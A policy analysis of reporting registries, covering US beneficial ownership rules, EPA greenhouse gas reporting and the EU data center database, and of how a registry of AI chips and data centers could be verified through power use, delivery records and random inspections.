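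Warnings become less effective if companies face no consequences for ignoring them. Pennsylvania's repeated citations of well operators hardly changed the rate of nonfiling. Reminders are still the sensible first step, because they cost little and show which companies need stronger enforcement. When Companies House expands its confirmation statement pilot, it could measure how much penalties add by delaying them for a random half of the companies that ignore a warning, then comparing how many in each half file over the next few months. This would measure the effect of penalties better than counting notices.

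## How US reporting duties were narrowed or withdrawn

Penalties and reminders have no effect once a government stops requiring the report. Since 2025, the US Treasury has exempted more than 99% of the companies that the Corporate Transparency Act (CTA) originally covered, and EPA has proposed ending most of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program (GHGRP). Both agencies acted without a repeal by Congress.

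### A deadline that kept moving

Congress enacted the CTA on 1 January 2021 by overriding President Trump's veto, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) issued the reporting rule in September 2022 and began accepting reports in January 2024. The Act exempted 23 kinds of organization, many of which, such as banks and insurers, already reported to a regulator. That left an estimated 32,556,929 companies required to report, according to GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026).

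A company had to give each owner's name, date of birth, address and identity document number, with an image of the document. The Treasury inspector general's *Beneficial Ownership Information Report* (2026) puts the maximum criminal penalty for willfully failing to report or filing false information at two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. There was also a civil penalty of $591 a day, according to the *Federal Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting FAQs* from NFIB, a small-business lobby group.

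Companies formed before 2024 had a year to file. Court orders then changed the deadline, as FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) describes. This interim rule exempted US companies.

| Date | Event | Deadline for a US company formed before 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2024 | Reporting begins | 1 January 2025 |
| 3 December 2024 | A federal court in Texas blocks the law nationwide | Suspended |
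| 7 January 2025 | A second Texas court issues a similar order | Suspended |
| 23 January 2025 | The Supreme Court lifts the first order | Suspended by the second order |
| 18 February 2025 | The second court lifts its own order | 21 March 2025 |
| 2 March 2025 | Treasury says it will not penalize US companies | 21 March 2025, with no penalty |
| 26 March 2025 | The interim rule exempts US companies | None |
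| 14 August 2026 | The final rule makes the exemption permanent | None |

From 2 March, the expected penalty for a US company that didn't file was zero, although the law still required a report.

### How many had filed

By November 2024, companies had filed about 6.5 million beneficial ownership reports. A FinCEN official quoted in The Tax Adviser's *BOI update* (2024) said filings were keeping pace with the formation of new businesses, which had only 90 days to file. Most older companies were apparently waiting to file.

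PYMNTS's *30% of Small Businesses Have Filed Beneficial Ownership Information Reports* put the total at about 9.5 million reports filed by 1 December, with a million more arriving each week. That left about 23 million companies with a month to file, which would have required more than five million reports a week. The court order came two days later, so it did not cause the shortfall up to that point, though it may have prevented a last-minute rush.

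Companies kept filing after the order. CFO Brew's *While courts weigh in, some businesses file beneficial ownership voluntarily* (2025) counts nearly 4.5 million reports between 3 December and 16 January, about 800,000 of them after New Year's Day. That is about 860,000 a week in December and 370,000 a week in January. Some of these companies may not have heard about the order, and others may have expected a higher court to reverse it.

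Adding these reports to the earlier total gives about 14 million by mid-January 2025, or 43% of the estimated 32.6 million companies required to report. By the end of 2025 the total had passed 16 million, or 49%, according to Treasury OIG. Both percentages are rough, because the 32.6 million estimate was made before any company had filed. The totals may also include corrected reports, which would count some companies more than once.

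A company that hadn't filed by January 2025 may have been hiding its owner or just waiting for the courts.

### Why Treasury exempted US companies

The CTA lets Treasury exempt further classes of companies if their reports would not serve the public interest and would not be "highly useful" to law enforcement and national security agencies. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security must agree in writing. Treasury made that finding for every company formed in the United States, mainly because most of them are small, legitimate businesses.

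FinCEN had estimated the labor cost of initial reports at $21.7 billion in the first year, or about $670 per company, and $3.3 billion in each later year. Updates would have added $1 billion in the first year and $2.3 billion in each later year. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms within the federal government, supported FinCEN's interim final rule (*Advocacy Commends FinCEN Interim Final Rule on Beneficial Ownership*, 2025).

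NFIB claims a much larger saving of more than $128 billion, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *FinCEN Permanently Nixes Beneficial Ownership Reporting*. FinCEN estimated that initial and updated reports would cost an average of $8.9 billion a year over the first five years. At that rate, $128 billion would cover more than 14 years of reporting.

Small firms also struggled to work out what they had to do. By the end of 2025, FinCEN's help desk had opened more than 355,000 inquiries. When deadlines change every few weeks, a business owner can easily mistake a fraudulent demand for a real one. The inspector general received 13 complaints about apparent attempts to defraud filers, 12 of which seemed to involve the same fake government organization.

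FinCEN had no comparable estimate of the benefits. It acknowledged in the interim rule that it had not yet been able to quantify the value of the lost information, and that exempting US companies could increase the risk of financial crime. It argued that banks reduce this risk by asking businesses who owns them when they open an account.

Banks' records of their customers' owners are a weak substitute for a national database. An investigator would first have to know which bank to ask, and a company that only holds land may have no US bank account. In February 2026 FinCEN also relaxed the banks' duty to check owners. They now have to do so only when a customer opens its first account, when new facts cast doubt on the earlier information, or when their own risk procedures call for it.

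### The final rule and the deletion of earlier reports

On 11 August 2026, the U.S. Department of the Treasury announced the final rule and said that FinCEN would delete the information it already held about US persons (*FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues explain that the agency plans to search the database once and also remove records of US companies (*FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*). It won't delete information about US persons that arrives after 10 February 2027.

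Companies formed abroad must still report if they register to do business in a US state, but they name only their foreign owners. If all the owners are American, the company still files a report, but it names no owners. FinCEN expected about 20,000 companies to report in the first year under the interim rule, or 0.06% of the original number. It had received about 15,000 reports from foreign companies by the end of 2025.

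### Choosing a domestic company

The remaining duty depends on where a company was formed, regardless of where its owner lives. Suppose a man in Cyprus wants to buy an office building in Florida. If he sets up a company in Cyprus and registers it in Florida, the company has to name him in a report to FinCEN. If he sets up a Delaware company instead, it doesn't have to report him. Foreigners can generally own US companies without restriction, as GAO notes, and they form them in much the same way as Americans do.

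An owner with something to hide can therefore easily avoid the registry without breaking the reporting rules. The foreign companies that still report may be the ones whose owners have the least reason to avoid it. The registry would be of little use for finding hidden owners even if every remaining report were accurate.

State records supply little of the missing ownership information. Thirty states ask for the names of the members or managers of a limited liability company (LLC), but a manager may be an employee with no stake. Delaware asks for neither. New York passed its own ownership law for LLCs, which took effect in January 2026, but the law uses the federal definition of a reporting company. Because Treasury narrowed that definition, New York's law now covers only LLCs formed abroad.

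GAO recommended that Treasury identify ways to address the risks from the exemptions, but Treasury disagreed. GAO's evidence consists mainly of criminal cases and risk assessments, which show that criminals use US shell companies but not how many cases the registry would have helped to solve.

### Privacy, state power and police work

More than two dozen Republican attorneys general also objected to the CTA itself, arguing in a brief that the power to regulate corporations belongs to the states (Bloomberg Law, *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review*, 2026). Other challengers argued that compulsory reports violate the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. The database was never public, and misusing it was punishable by up to five years in prison, but it held images of millions of passports and driver's licenses that could still be stolen.

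In December 2025 a federal appeals court rejected both constitutional arguments, holding that Congress had the power to pass the CTA and that the law does not violate the Fourth Amendment on its face. The ruling leaves room for objections to how the government applies the law in particular cases. The National Small Business Association then asked the Supreme Court to strike the law down so that no later administration could revive it for US companies, according to Law360's *Corp. Transparency Law Unconstitutional, Justices Told*. The government replied that the new rule might make the case moot, according to MLex's *New rule may render Corporate Transparency Act case moot*. On 5 October 2026 the Court declined to hear two challenges to the law, so a future Treasury could still try to restore the reporting duty.

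Three weeks later, the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued, arguing that Treasury had used a power to make exceptions to cancel nearly the whole law. *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the database as a way to trace dirty money and stolen assets, and warns that the records due for deletion may contain evidence of unsolved crimes. The states want the court to cancel both rules and to stop the deletion while the case continues.

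Police and prosecutors had little time to show how useful the database could be. Treasury gave six law enforcement agencies access to it in 2024, and federal agencies kept requesting the information after the exemption, according to Accounting Today's *FinCEN reduced access to beneficial ownership information*. Their requests suggest that they expected the data to be useful, but don't show that the entries were correct.

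In November 2026 it was unclear whether FinCEN had begun deleting records, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. On 30 November a bipartisan group of 19 attorneys general opposed a National Archives proposal to let FinCEN destroy about 15 million records, according to the California Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration’s Proposed Destruction* (2026).

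### The proposal to end greenhouse gas reporting

In September 2025, EPA proposed ending GHGRP reporting for every source category except oil and gas, and suspending it until 2034 for most of that industry. Congress has postponed a charge on the industry's methane emissions until the same year. EPA argued that the Clean Air Act doesn't require reports from the other categories, that these reports do nothing to improve air quality, and that ending them would save companies up to $2.4 billion.

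Some of the companies that would benefit from that saving didn't want the program to end. Carbon storage companies depend on the reports for their tax credit. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) reports that oil and gas companies tried to save the federal system but weaken its methane rules. An official figure can be useful to a gas producer whose customers ask about emissions, especially if the figure is low.

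The industry's position could be better or worse for accuracy than ending the program, depending on how the data are used. If companies kept filing but returned to the old standard factor for engines, coverage would stay the same, but the reports would again omit most of the methane in engine exhaust. Researchers could still find the error by comparing the reports with aerial measurements, but a reader who accepted the national total without checking it would underestimate emissions.

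If the program ended, a state that uses the federal reports for its own climate policy would have to collect the figures itself. Companies with sites in several states might then have to follow several sets of rules, which would reduce the promised saving.

The proposal was still pending in mid-October 2026, more than a year after EPA made it. Meanwhile, EPA had moved the deadline for reports on 2025 emissions from March to October 2026.

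### Why companies wait

A company that expects the government to cancel a duty has a good reason to file as late as possible:

expected saving from waiting = probability of cancellation × cost of filing

If an ownership report costs $670 to file and there is a 30% chance that a court will block the law, waiting saves a company about $200 on average, and it costs nothing as long as the company can still file on the last day. Even companies that intend to comply will therefore tend to wait, and if the law survives, millions of reports may arrive just before the deadline.

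Waiting does more harm to emissions data than to ownership data, because a company can usually look up last year's owners in its own records but can't go back and measure last year's methane. If a gas producer puts off buying a flow meter for a year because EPA may drop the requirement, it will have to estimate that year's emissions even if the requirement stays.

The CTA also rewarded the companies that waited longest to file. Companies spent about $9 billion on the 14 million reports filed by mid-January 2025, if each report cost the average $670. The total may be lower, since companies with one obvious owner could file cheaply and had less reason to delay. Companies that ignored the law until March paid nothing. If the states win their lawsuit after FinCEN has deleted the records, the early filers may have to report again. Their accountants may well advise them to delay filing the next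 time Congress creates a registry.

### Gaps in the record

US companies have had no duty to correct their ownership entries since March 2025. If 10% of the companies changed owners each year, about 13% of the entries would have been out of date by the time Treasury announced the final rule. An investigator could still use the entries to find out who owned a company in 2024, but only if FinCEN keeps them.

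A gap in emissions reports is hardest to repair when the method changes at the same time. Suppose a company's 2024 emissions are 100 tonnes under the old method and 150 under the new one. If it reports 100 for 2024, then nothing until it reports 140 under the new method for 2028, its emissions appear to have risen by 40% when they fell by about 7%. Calculating one year's emissions both ways would reveal the difference. For oil and gas, that year would be 2025, the first year of data that EPA proposed not to collect.

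Deleting the ownership reports would also make it impossible to find out how accurate they were. Nobody has published an error rate for them. To estimate one, FinCEN would have to draw a random sample before the deletion.

The national greenhouse gas inventory, which draws on GHGRP data, has also become less reliable as a benchmark. *The University of Maryland steps up* (Lyon, 2026) reports that EPA failed to release its annual inventory report two years in a row and that a research center at the university produced its own. Outside researchers can redo the government's calculations, but they have no authority to collect the underlying data, such as a refinery's fuel records.

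## Existing reporting duties for AI chips and data centers

While the Treasury and EPA were cutting back their registries, members of Congress proposed new ones for data centers. The Commerce Department told companies that trade in AI chips to find out who would use the chips. The EU already has a database of data centers. Each of these schemes covers only part of what a full compute registry would.

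A full registry would list each site's operator and power supply, the type and number of its chips, and who owns and uses them. Different officials would need different entries. A grid planner needs to know where a new 100-megawatt load will connect, but not which chips will use the power. An export-control officer needs the number of chips and the names of their users, because a buyer can resell chips, or rent them out over the internet, to a company that isn't allowed to buy them. An agency worried about dangerous AI models needs to know who controls enough linked chips to train one.

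### The EU database

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report once a year. A site would reach that threshold with about 400 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips, since each needs roughly 1.3 kilowatts including its share of the server. Operators file a separate report for each data center (European Commission, 2024).

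Each report names the site's owner and operator and gives its location, installed power, floor area, energy and water use, waste heat and data traffic. It doesn't give the number of chips, and the closest item is a measure of server capacity. According to the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), written by consultants, this measure may have been too vague to capture servers built around graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. The omission fits the database's purpose, since the regulation behind it, published on EUR-Lex, is concerned with energy, water and waste heat.

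The first reports, covering 2023, were due by 15 September 2024. By 20 June 2025 the database had reports from 770 sites, or 35% of the 2,199 data centers that the consultants estimated were in the EU.

| Country | Estimated data centers | Sites that filed | Share | Filed and above 500 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% | 262 |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% | 114 |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% | 39 |
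| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% | 18 |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% | 7 |
| Czechia | 50 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| EU | 2,199 | 770 | 35% | 608 |

The 35% is the share of an estimated 2,199 data centers that filed, and both that estimate and the 770 filers include sites too small to have to report. The compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many sites were eligible, although the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres* describes the filers as about 36% of eligible sites. The 608 filers known to be above 500 kilowatts would be 28% of those required to report if every estimated site were above that threshold, and 55% if only half were.

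The estimate is also uncertain because it relies heavily on Data Center Map, a commercial directory that operators join voluntarily. Elsewhere, the consultants use another directory's count of 529 data centers for Germany, which would lower the German filing rate from 73% to 63%.

Germany's energy efficiency law, passed in November 2023, requires sites of 300 kilowatts or more to report. This lower threshold explains only part of Germany's higher reporting rate. Even counting only filers above 500 kilowatts, Germany had reports from 57% of its estimated sites, compared with 20% in the rest of the EU. The national law may have made operators more aware of the duty to report, but the consultants didn't test this.

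Governments caused some of the missing reports. Ireland had trouble setting up a system to collect the data, and Estonia supplied ranges instead of figures. In the registries of wells and overseas property owners, the missing companies held a smaller share of the total than their number would suggest. That may not be true of data centers, because Ireland hosts many of the large US cloud companies' European data centers and only 18 Irish sites filed.

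Many operators also lacked sufficient or accurate data, according to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*. Uptime Intelligence reports that in the first round, operators could leave out most energy and water figures if they had no system for collecting them in 2023. Yet 97% of the sites that filed gave a usable figure for total energy, so operators without good meters may have filed nothing rather than an incomplete report.

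### Errors in the European reports

The consultants checked whether each site's figures were consistent with one another. One check was that installed power in kilowatts did not exceed the year's energy use in kilowatt-hours. Any site that runs for the equivalent of at least one hour a year at full power should pass, but about 21 of 756 sites failed. A site that had only just opened could fail even if its figures were correct. Another likely cause is a mistaken unit.

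In a stricter test, the consultants divided each site's yearly energy use by its installed power to get the number of hours it would take to use that energy at full power. The result can't exceed the 8,760 hours in a normal year, and the consultants also doubted results below 50 hours. This test flagged 183 sites. The assessment rates 76.8% of filers as reliable overall and 151 as potentially unreliable, but the 151 can't include all 183 sites that this test flagged.

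The averages also look wrong. The average installed power was 17,075 kilowatts, but the average energy use over the year was equivalent to a constant draw of only about 2,260 kilowatts. Two 5-megawatt sites entering watts instead of kilowatts would raise the average installed power by about 13,800 kilowatts. The median of 1,287 kilowatts is much more plausible because a few huge errors hardly affect it.

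Colocation sites, which rent out space, power and cooling to companies that bring their own servers, made up 54% of the filers. Their operators know how much electricity a tenant draws, but may not know the capacity of the tenant's servers, and contracts may stop them from passing on what they do know. For the first two rounds, the regulation let them estimate server capacity. A compute registry would have the same problem with its most important entry, the number of chips.

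Reports are now due every May. The European Commission planned to adopt a package in the second quarter of 2026 that would assess the data and introduce an energy rating for data centers.

### The 2024 proposal in the United States

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, proposed a reporting duty much closer to a compute registry. Its announcement, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), says the reports would help the government understand the capabilities and security of the most advanced AI systems.

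Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) describes a proposed rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on their plans for the next six months. The rule would have covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and clusters of linked chips that could perform at least 10^20 operations a second over connections of 300 gigabits a second or faster. After each report, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have sent questions about matters such as cybersecurity and safety tests. Companies would have had 30 days to answer, and seven days to answer any follow-up.

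An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so the cluster threshold of 10^20 operations a second was equivalent to about 100,000 chips. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in 1,000,000 seconds, or less than 12 days. A cluster of 20,000 chips would take 58 days at full speed, or nearly five months at 40% of full speed. The developer would have had to report a model trained this way, even though the owner of the smaller cluster would not have had to report the cluster itself.

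The proposal appears never to have taken effect. It relied on a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The administration has since used voluntary arrangements with AI developers, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026).

### Bills on data centers

U.S. Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (S.5054) on 21 July 2026. The bill would require the operator of any data center with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts to report its monthly electricity and water use, peak demand, power contracts and backup generators. Federal agencies would publish the reports. The bill would exempt sites that the federal government owns and runs for itself, and it would not require operators to report chip counts.

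Operators would also have to send estimates 180 days before a new site opened. After that, each report would be due by 31 December of the following year, so figures for January 2027 could arrive as late as December 2028. That may be soon enough for a study of water use, but chips would often have moved by the time an official used the report to look for them.

Some features of the bill would help accuracy. Officials could ask electric and water utilities for information about the same sites, and confidentiality agreements could not block the required disclosures. An operator that knowingly filed a false report would face a penalty of up to $100,000 a day. The maximum penalty for negligence is $50,000 a day. King & Spalding reads the negligence penalty as covering misleading reports, but the bill's text applies it only to operators that fail to submit a report, so a careless error might carry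 no penalty. King & Spalding also notes that the bill doesn't say which federal agency would collect the penalties, and considers the bill unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends.

The bill's reach would depend on how it defines "data center." Its disclosure rules use the definition in a 2007 energy law, under which a data center can be a free-standing building or a facility inside a larger one. A campus of four separate 20-megawatt buildings might therefore owe no report, despite drawing 80 megawatts. The bill's tax provisions use a different definition that includes groups of buildings. They cover sites with at least one GPU where at least 20% of the site is used for AI, but don't specify how to measure that share. If AI servers fill 15% of the floor but use half the power, whether the site is covered depends on which measure is used.

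Another bill, from Senator Richard Durbin, would also apply to sites of 25 megawatts or more, but operators would report to states, which would pass on only anonymized totals, according to PolicyRisk's *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026* (2026). Federal officials therefore could not compare a site's report with its power bill. A House bill would instead have the Commerce Department survey data centers' resource use (AIP's *Data Center Resource Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026)).

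### What the export rules require companies to find out

The November 2026 export rule comes closest to recording who uses AI chips. Before it, the Commerce Department had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center in a third country could therefore rent chips to a Chinese company that would have needed a license to import them.

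Since 19 November, companies have needed a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, less than a hundredth of the 2024 proposal's threshold for clusters.

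Chip exporters and data centers must investigate their customers, including anyone who directly or indirectly owns or controls them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). To know whether it needs a license, a data center also has to track how much computing power these customers receive. Data centers that already served such customers above the licensing threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a license.

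These records mostly stay with the companies. The government sees them when someone applies for a license, so the rule doesn't produce a list of all chips. The rule also combines the capacity of several data centers only if they are linked, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected data centers, 2,100 in all, without any of the data centers crossing the threshold.

The rule also depends on ownership information, so it has the same weaknesses as the ownership registers. If the customer is a Delaware company, neither the state nor the Treasury now collects its owner's name, so the data center may have to rely on what the customer says about who owns it.

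Exporters will report some shipments to the government. The rule requires a license for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts sales to companies headquartered in the US if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. Under an earlier rule from January 2026, exporters seeking a license to send Nvidia's H200 chips to China or Macau must name the intended remote users in eight countries and territories, including China and Russia. An outside laboratory must also confirm what the chips in each shipment can do, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Officials therefore get information about both the chips and their users, but exporters list the users they expect before the chips are running.

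### One building, four companies

Suppose a property company owns a building and leases it to a colocation firm, which runs the power and cooling. A cloud company installs 20,000 H100s there and rents them all to an AI developer. The building draws about 31 megawatts, counting an extra 20% for cooling. The table shows who would report under each scheme if it applied to this building.

| Scheme | Reporting unit | Threshold in H100 chips | Who would report |
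|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | Data center | About 400 | Colocation firm, as power use |
| US proposal of 2024 | Cluster or model | About 100,000 for a cluster | Nobody, unless the developer trains a model above 10^26 operations |
| S.5054 | Data center | About 16,000 | Colocation firm, cloud company or both, as power use |
| US export rule of November 2026 | Transaction | About 760 serving covered customers | Exporter or cloud company, if it needs a license or uses the reporting exemption |

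S.5054 defines an operator as anyone who operates a covered data center. The colocation firm operates the building and the cloud company operates the servers, so both might report the same 31 megawatts, or each might leave the reporting to the other. If two cloud companies shared the building equally and each treated its own hall as a data center, both halls would fall below the 25-megawatt threshold and nobody would report.

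Broader wording reduces the risk of gaps but creates duplicates. Senator Josh Hawley's bill, the *GRID Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), covers any private company that "owns, operates, or maintains" a data center, so the property company, the colocation firm and a maintenance contractor could all have to report on one building. Under the 2024 proposal, a cluster of 100,000 chips could have appeared in both the cloud company's report and the developer's report on its model. An official who added the two together would count 200,000 chips.

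Duplicates are easy to remove if every report identifies the site and the other companies involved. The EU database records the owner and operator of each data center, which would be enough to match the property company with the colocation firm, but it doesn't record the cloud company that owns the chips or the developer that uses them.

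## A worked check of a registry of AI chips and data centers

Suppose a country sets up a full compute registry, and the operator of one data center declares 100,000 H100 chips. An official can check the declaration against the site's electricity use, the manufacturers' delivery records and a random sample of the chips.

### The electricity meter

An H100 can draw 700 watts, but its server also contains ordinary processors and fans, and the site needs networking equipment and cooling. If each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts of computing equipment, and cooling and electrical losses add 20%, the declared chips should draw:

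100,000 × 1.4 kilowatts × 1.2 = 168 megawatts

The meter shows 210 megawatts. At 1.68 kilowatts per chip, the extra 42 megawatts would power 25,000 undeclared chips.

That result depends on several assumptions. The number of chips implied by the meter is:

chips = (site power ÷ overhead − other computing) ÷ (power per chip × load)

Overhead is the site's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment, and load is the share of full power at which the chips run. The table changes one assumption at a time.

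| Assumption | Chips implied by 210 megawatts | Undeclared chips |
|---|---|---|
| As above, with chips at full power | 125,000 | 25,000 |
| Overhead of 1.4 | 107,000 | 7,000 |
| Overhead of 1.5 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 14 megawatts of ordinary servers | 115,000 | 15,000 |
| 1.5 kilowatts per chip | 117,000 | 17,000 |
| Chips at 90% of full power | 139,000 | 39,000 |

These variations are realistic. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes estimates of AI hardware, assumes a peak overhead of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for most other operators. Inefficient cooling at an honest operator could therefore explain most of the gap.

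If the official's figures for overhead, power per chip and load each have an independent error of about 7%, the combined error is about 12%. The smallest statistically significant gap at the usual 95% level is then about 24,000 chips, so a gap of 25,000 is just large enough. If the official could read a separate meter on the computing equipment during a test at full power, only the power per chip would be uncertain, and the smallest significant gap would fall to about 14,000 chips.

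An operator that knows about the check can also defeat it. If it installs 125,000 chips and runs them at 80% of full power, the site draws the 168 megawatts expected for 100,000. It could also install newer chips. Suppose each needs 2.1 kilowatts and performs 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, the ratio Epoch AI gives for Google's TPUv7. About 67,000 of them would draw the expected power but provide as much computing as 153,000 H100s. A utility's records would not include any electricity that the site generates itself.

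Even a perfect match does not show who is using the chips or why. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training a model for crime requires the same hardware as training one for a socially useful purpose. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect that classifying a chip's work by its power use would be difficult if a government were trying to disguise it. They suggest that operators keep a record of what their chips do, so that inspectors can rerun some of the work and check whether enough unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

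### The manufacturers' delivery records

Every chip delivered to the operator should fall under one of these headings:

manufacturer shipments = registered + exported + retired + in stock + unaccounted for

Suppose manufacturers shipped 130,000 H100s to the operator. It registered 100,000, exported 10,000, retired 2,000 and has 3,000 in a warehouse. That leaves 15,000 unaccounted for.

If those 15,000 chips are running at the site, they draw about 25 megawatts. Ordinary servers using 14 megawatts, plus their cooling, would explain the other 17 megawatts. But the records would fit equally well if the site had inefficient cooling and the operator had smuggled the 15,000 chips abroad.

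A chip balance can be much more precise than a mass balance for a solvent, because each chip has a serial number. The official can compare one list with another to find which chips are missing.

It also helps that few companies design AI chips. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei designed most of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Officials could ask these five companies for records, compared with the 8,200 emitters that report to the GHGRP. They could then check those records against suppliers' records. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors and only three make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. An H100 contains 80 gigabytes of this memory, so a designer that left 100,000 of these chips out of its records would leave eight million gigabytes of its suppliers'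 memory unaccounted for.

The check has two weak points. A government can demand records only from companies under its jurisdiction, so a US registry might get no records from Huawei. And other companies, such as Dell and Supermicro, build many of the servers that contain Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia's records may not show the final owner.

### How accurate outside estimates are

Without the manufacturers' records, an official would have to rely on estimates. Epoch AI estimates the number of Nvidia chips by dividing the company's revenue from AI hardware by estimated prices. Its model gives 4.3 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 2.54 million of the newer Blackwell generation up to October 2025. Nvidia's chief executive put the figures at 4 million and 3 million. The Blackwell estimate is 15% below his figure, but the Hopper estimate is above his, so the combined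 total is only about 2% below Nvidia's. The comparison isn't fully independent, because Epoch AI took the chief executive's statement into account when it set its Hopper prices.

Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for chip sales run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. If the official's figure of 130,000 chips delivered to the operator were equally uncertain, the true number could be anywhere from 87,000 to 195,000. The number unaccounted for could then be anywhere from minus 28,000 to 80,000. A negative number would mean that the operator had declared chips it never received.

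Small mistakes also matter in world totals. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error in subtracting Oracle's chips that had inflated its world total by the equivalent of about a million H100s, or 5%. The error was larger than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the computing power smuggled to China through 2025. *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts that estimate at 660,000 H100-equivalents, about 3% of the world's stock, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

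The smuggling estimate combines two approaches. One starts from court cases and press investigations of chips leaving legal supply chains, and gives 530,000. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by their likely sales, and gives 700,000. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, although both use some of the same cases. The main uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible. If investigators had confirmed 150,000 smuggled chips, the total would be about 190,000 at a rate of 80% but 1.5 million at 10%.

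Registration delays can also make chips look missing. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, the latest quarter accounts for about a fifth of all the computing power ever sold. If owners had three months to register new chips, that fifth could be legally absent from the registry, which is several times the estimated smuggled share. The official would need the date of each delivery to tell delayed entries from missing chips.

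The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed provides a real example of a chip balance. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 justifies an investigation but does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that no chips were diverted.

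### Random inspections

To find out whether the 100,000 declared chips are really there, inspectors can pick serial numbers at random from the registry and ask to see those chips. If a share f of the entries is false, each inspection misses with probability 1 − f, so the chance that n inspections find at least one false entry is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of the entries are false, 59 inspections have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The same chance takes 299 inspections if 1% are false, and 2,995 if 0.1% are. The size of the registry hardly matters, so 59 inspections would work about as well for a registry of a million chips. But even if all 59 inspected chips are present, as many as 5,000 of the 100,000 could still be missing.

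The sample has to be made up of individual chips drawn from the whole registry, not of sites. Checking 59 chips in one hall would be easier, but the missing chips might all be registered to another hall.

Honest operators will also fail some inspections. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from a Washington think tank, estimates that about 5% of AI chips in data centers fail each year. If an operator replaces failed chips immediately but updates the registry every three months, about 0.6% of its entries will be out of date on average. A sample of 59 entries would then include at least one wrong entry about 31% of the time. Inspectors should ask for repair records before they treat a mismatch as fraud.

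Inspectors also need to know that the chips they see are real. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes smugglers showing inspectors non-functional replica servers after sending the real chips elsewhere.

### Sites that nobody registered

Sampling the registry can never find a chip that isn't in it. If the operator keeps its 15,000 missing chips in an unregistered building, inspectors could check all 100,000 registered chips and find nothing wrong.

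Drawing the sample from the manufacturers' delivery records would probably reveal that chips were missing, but not where they were. The missing chips make up 11.5% of the 130,000 delivered, so 25 random serial numbers would have a 95% chance of including at least one that the operator couldn't account for.

Finding the building requires evidence from outside the registry. Data centers usually need air quality permits for their backup generators, and these permits often state the number and capacity of the generators. A large site also needs a substation, and its cooling equipment is usually visible from above. Epoch AI discovered Amazon and Microsoft data centers in Ohio while searching satellite images for one of Meta's.

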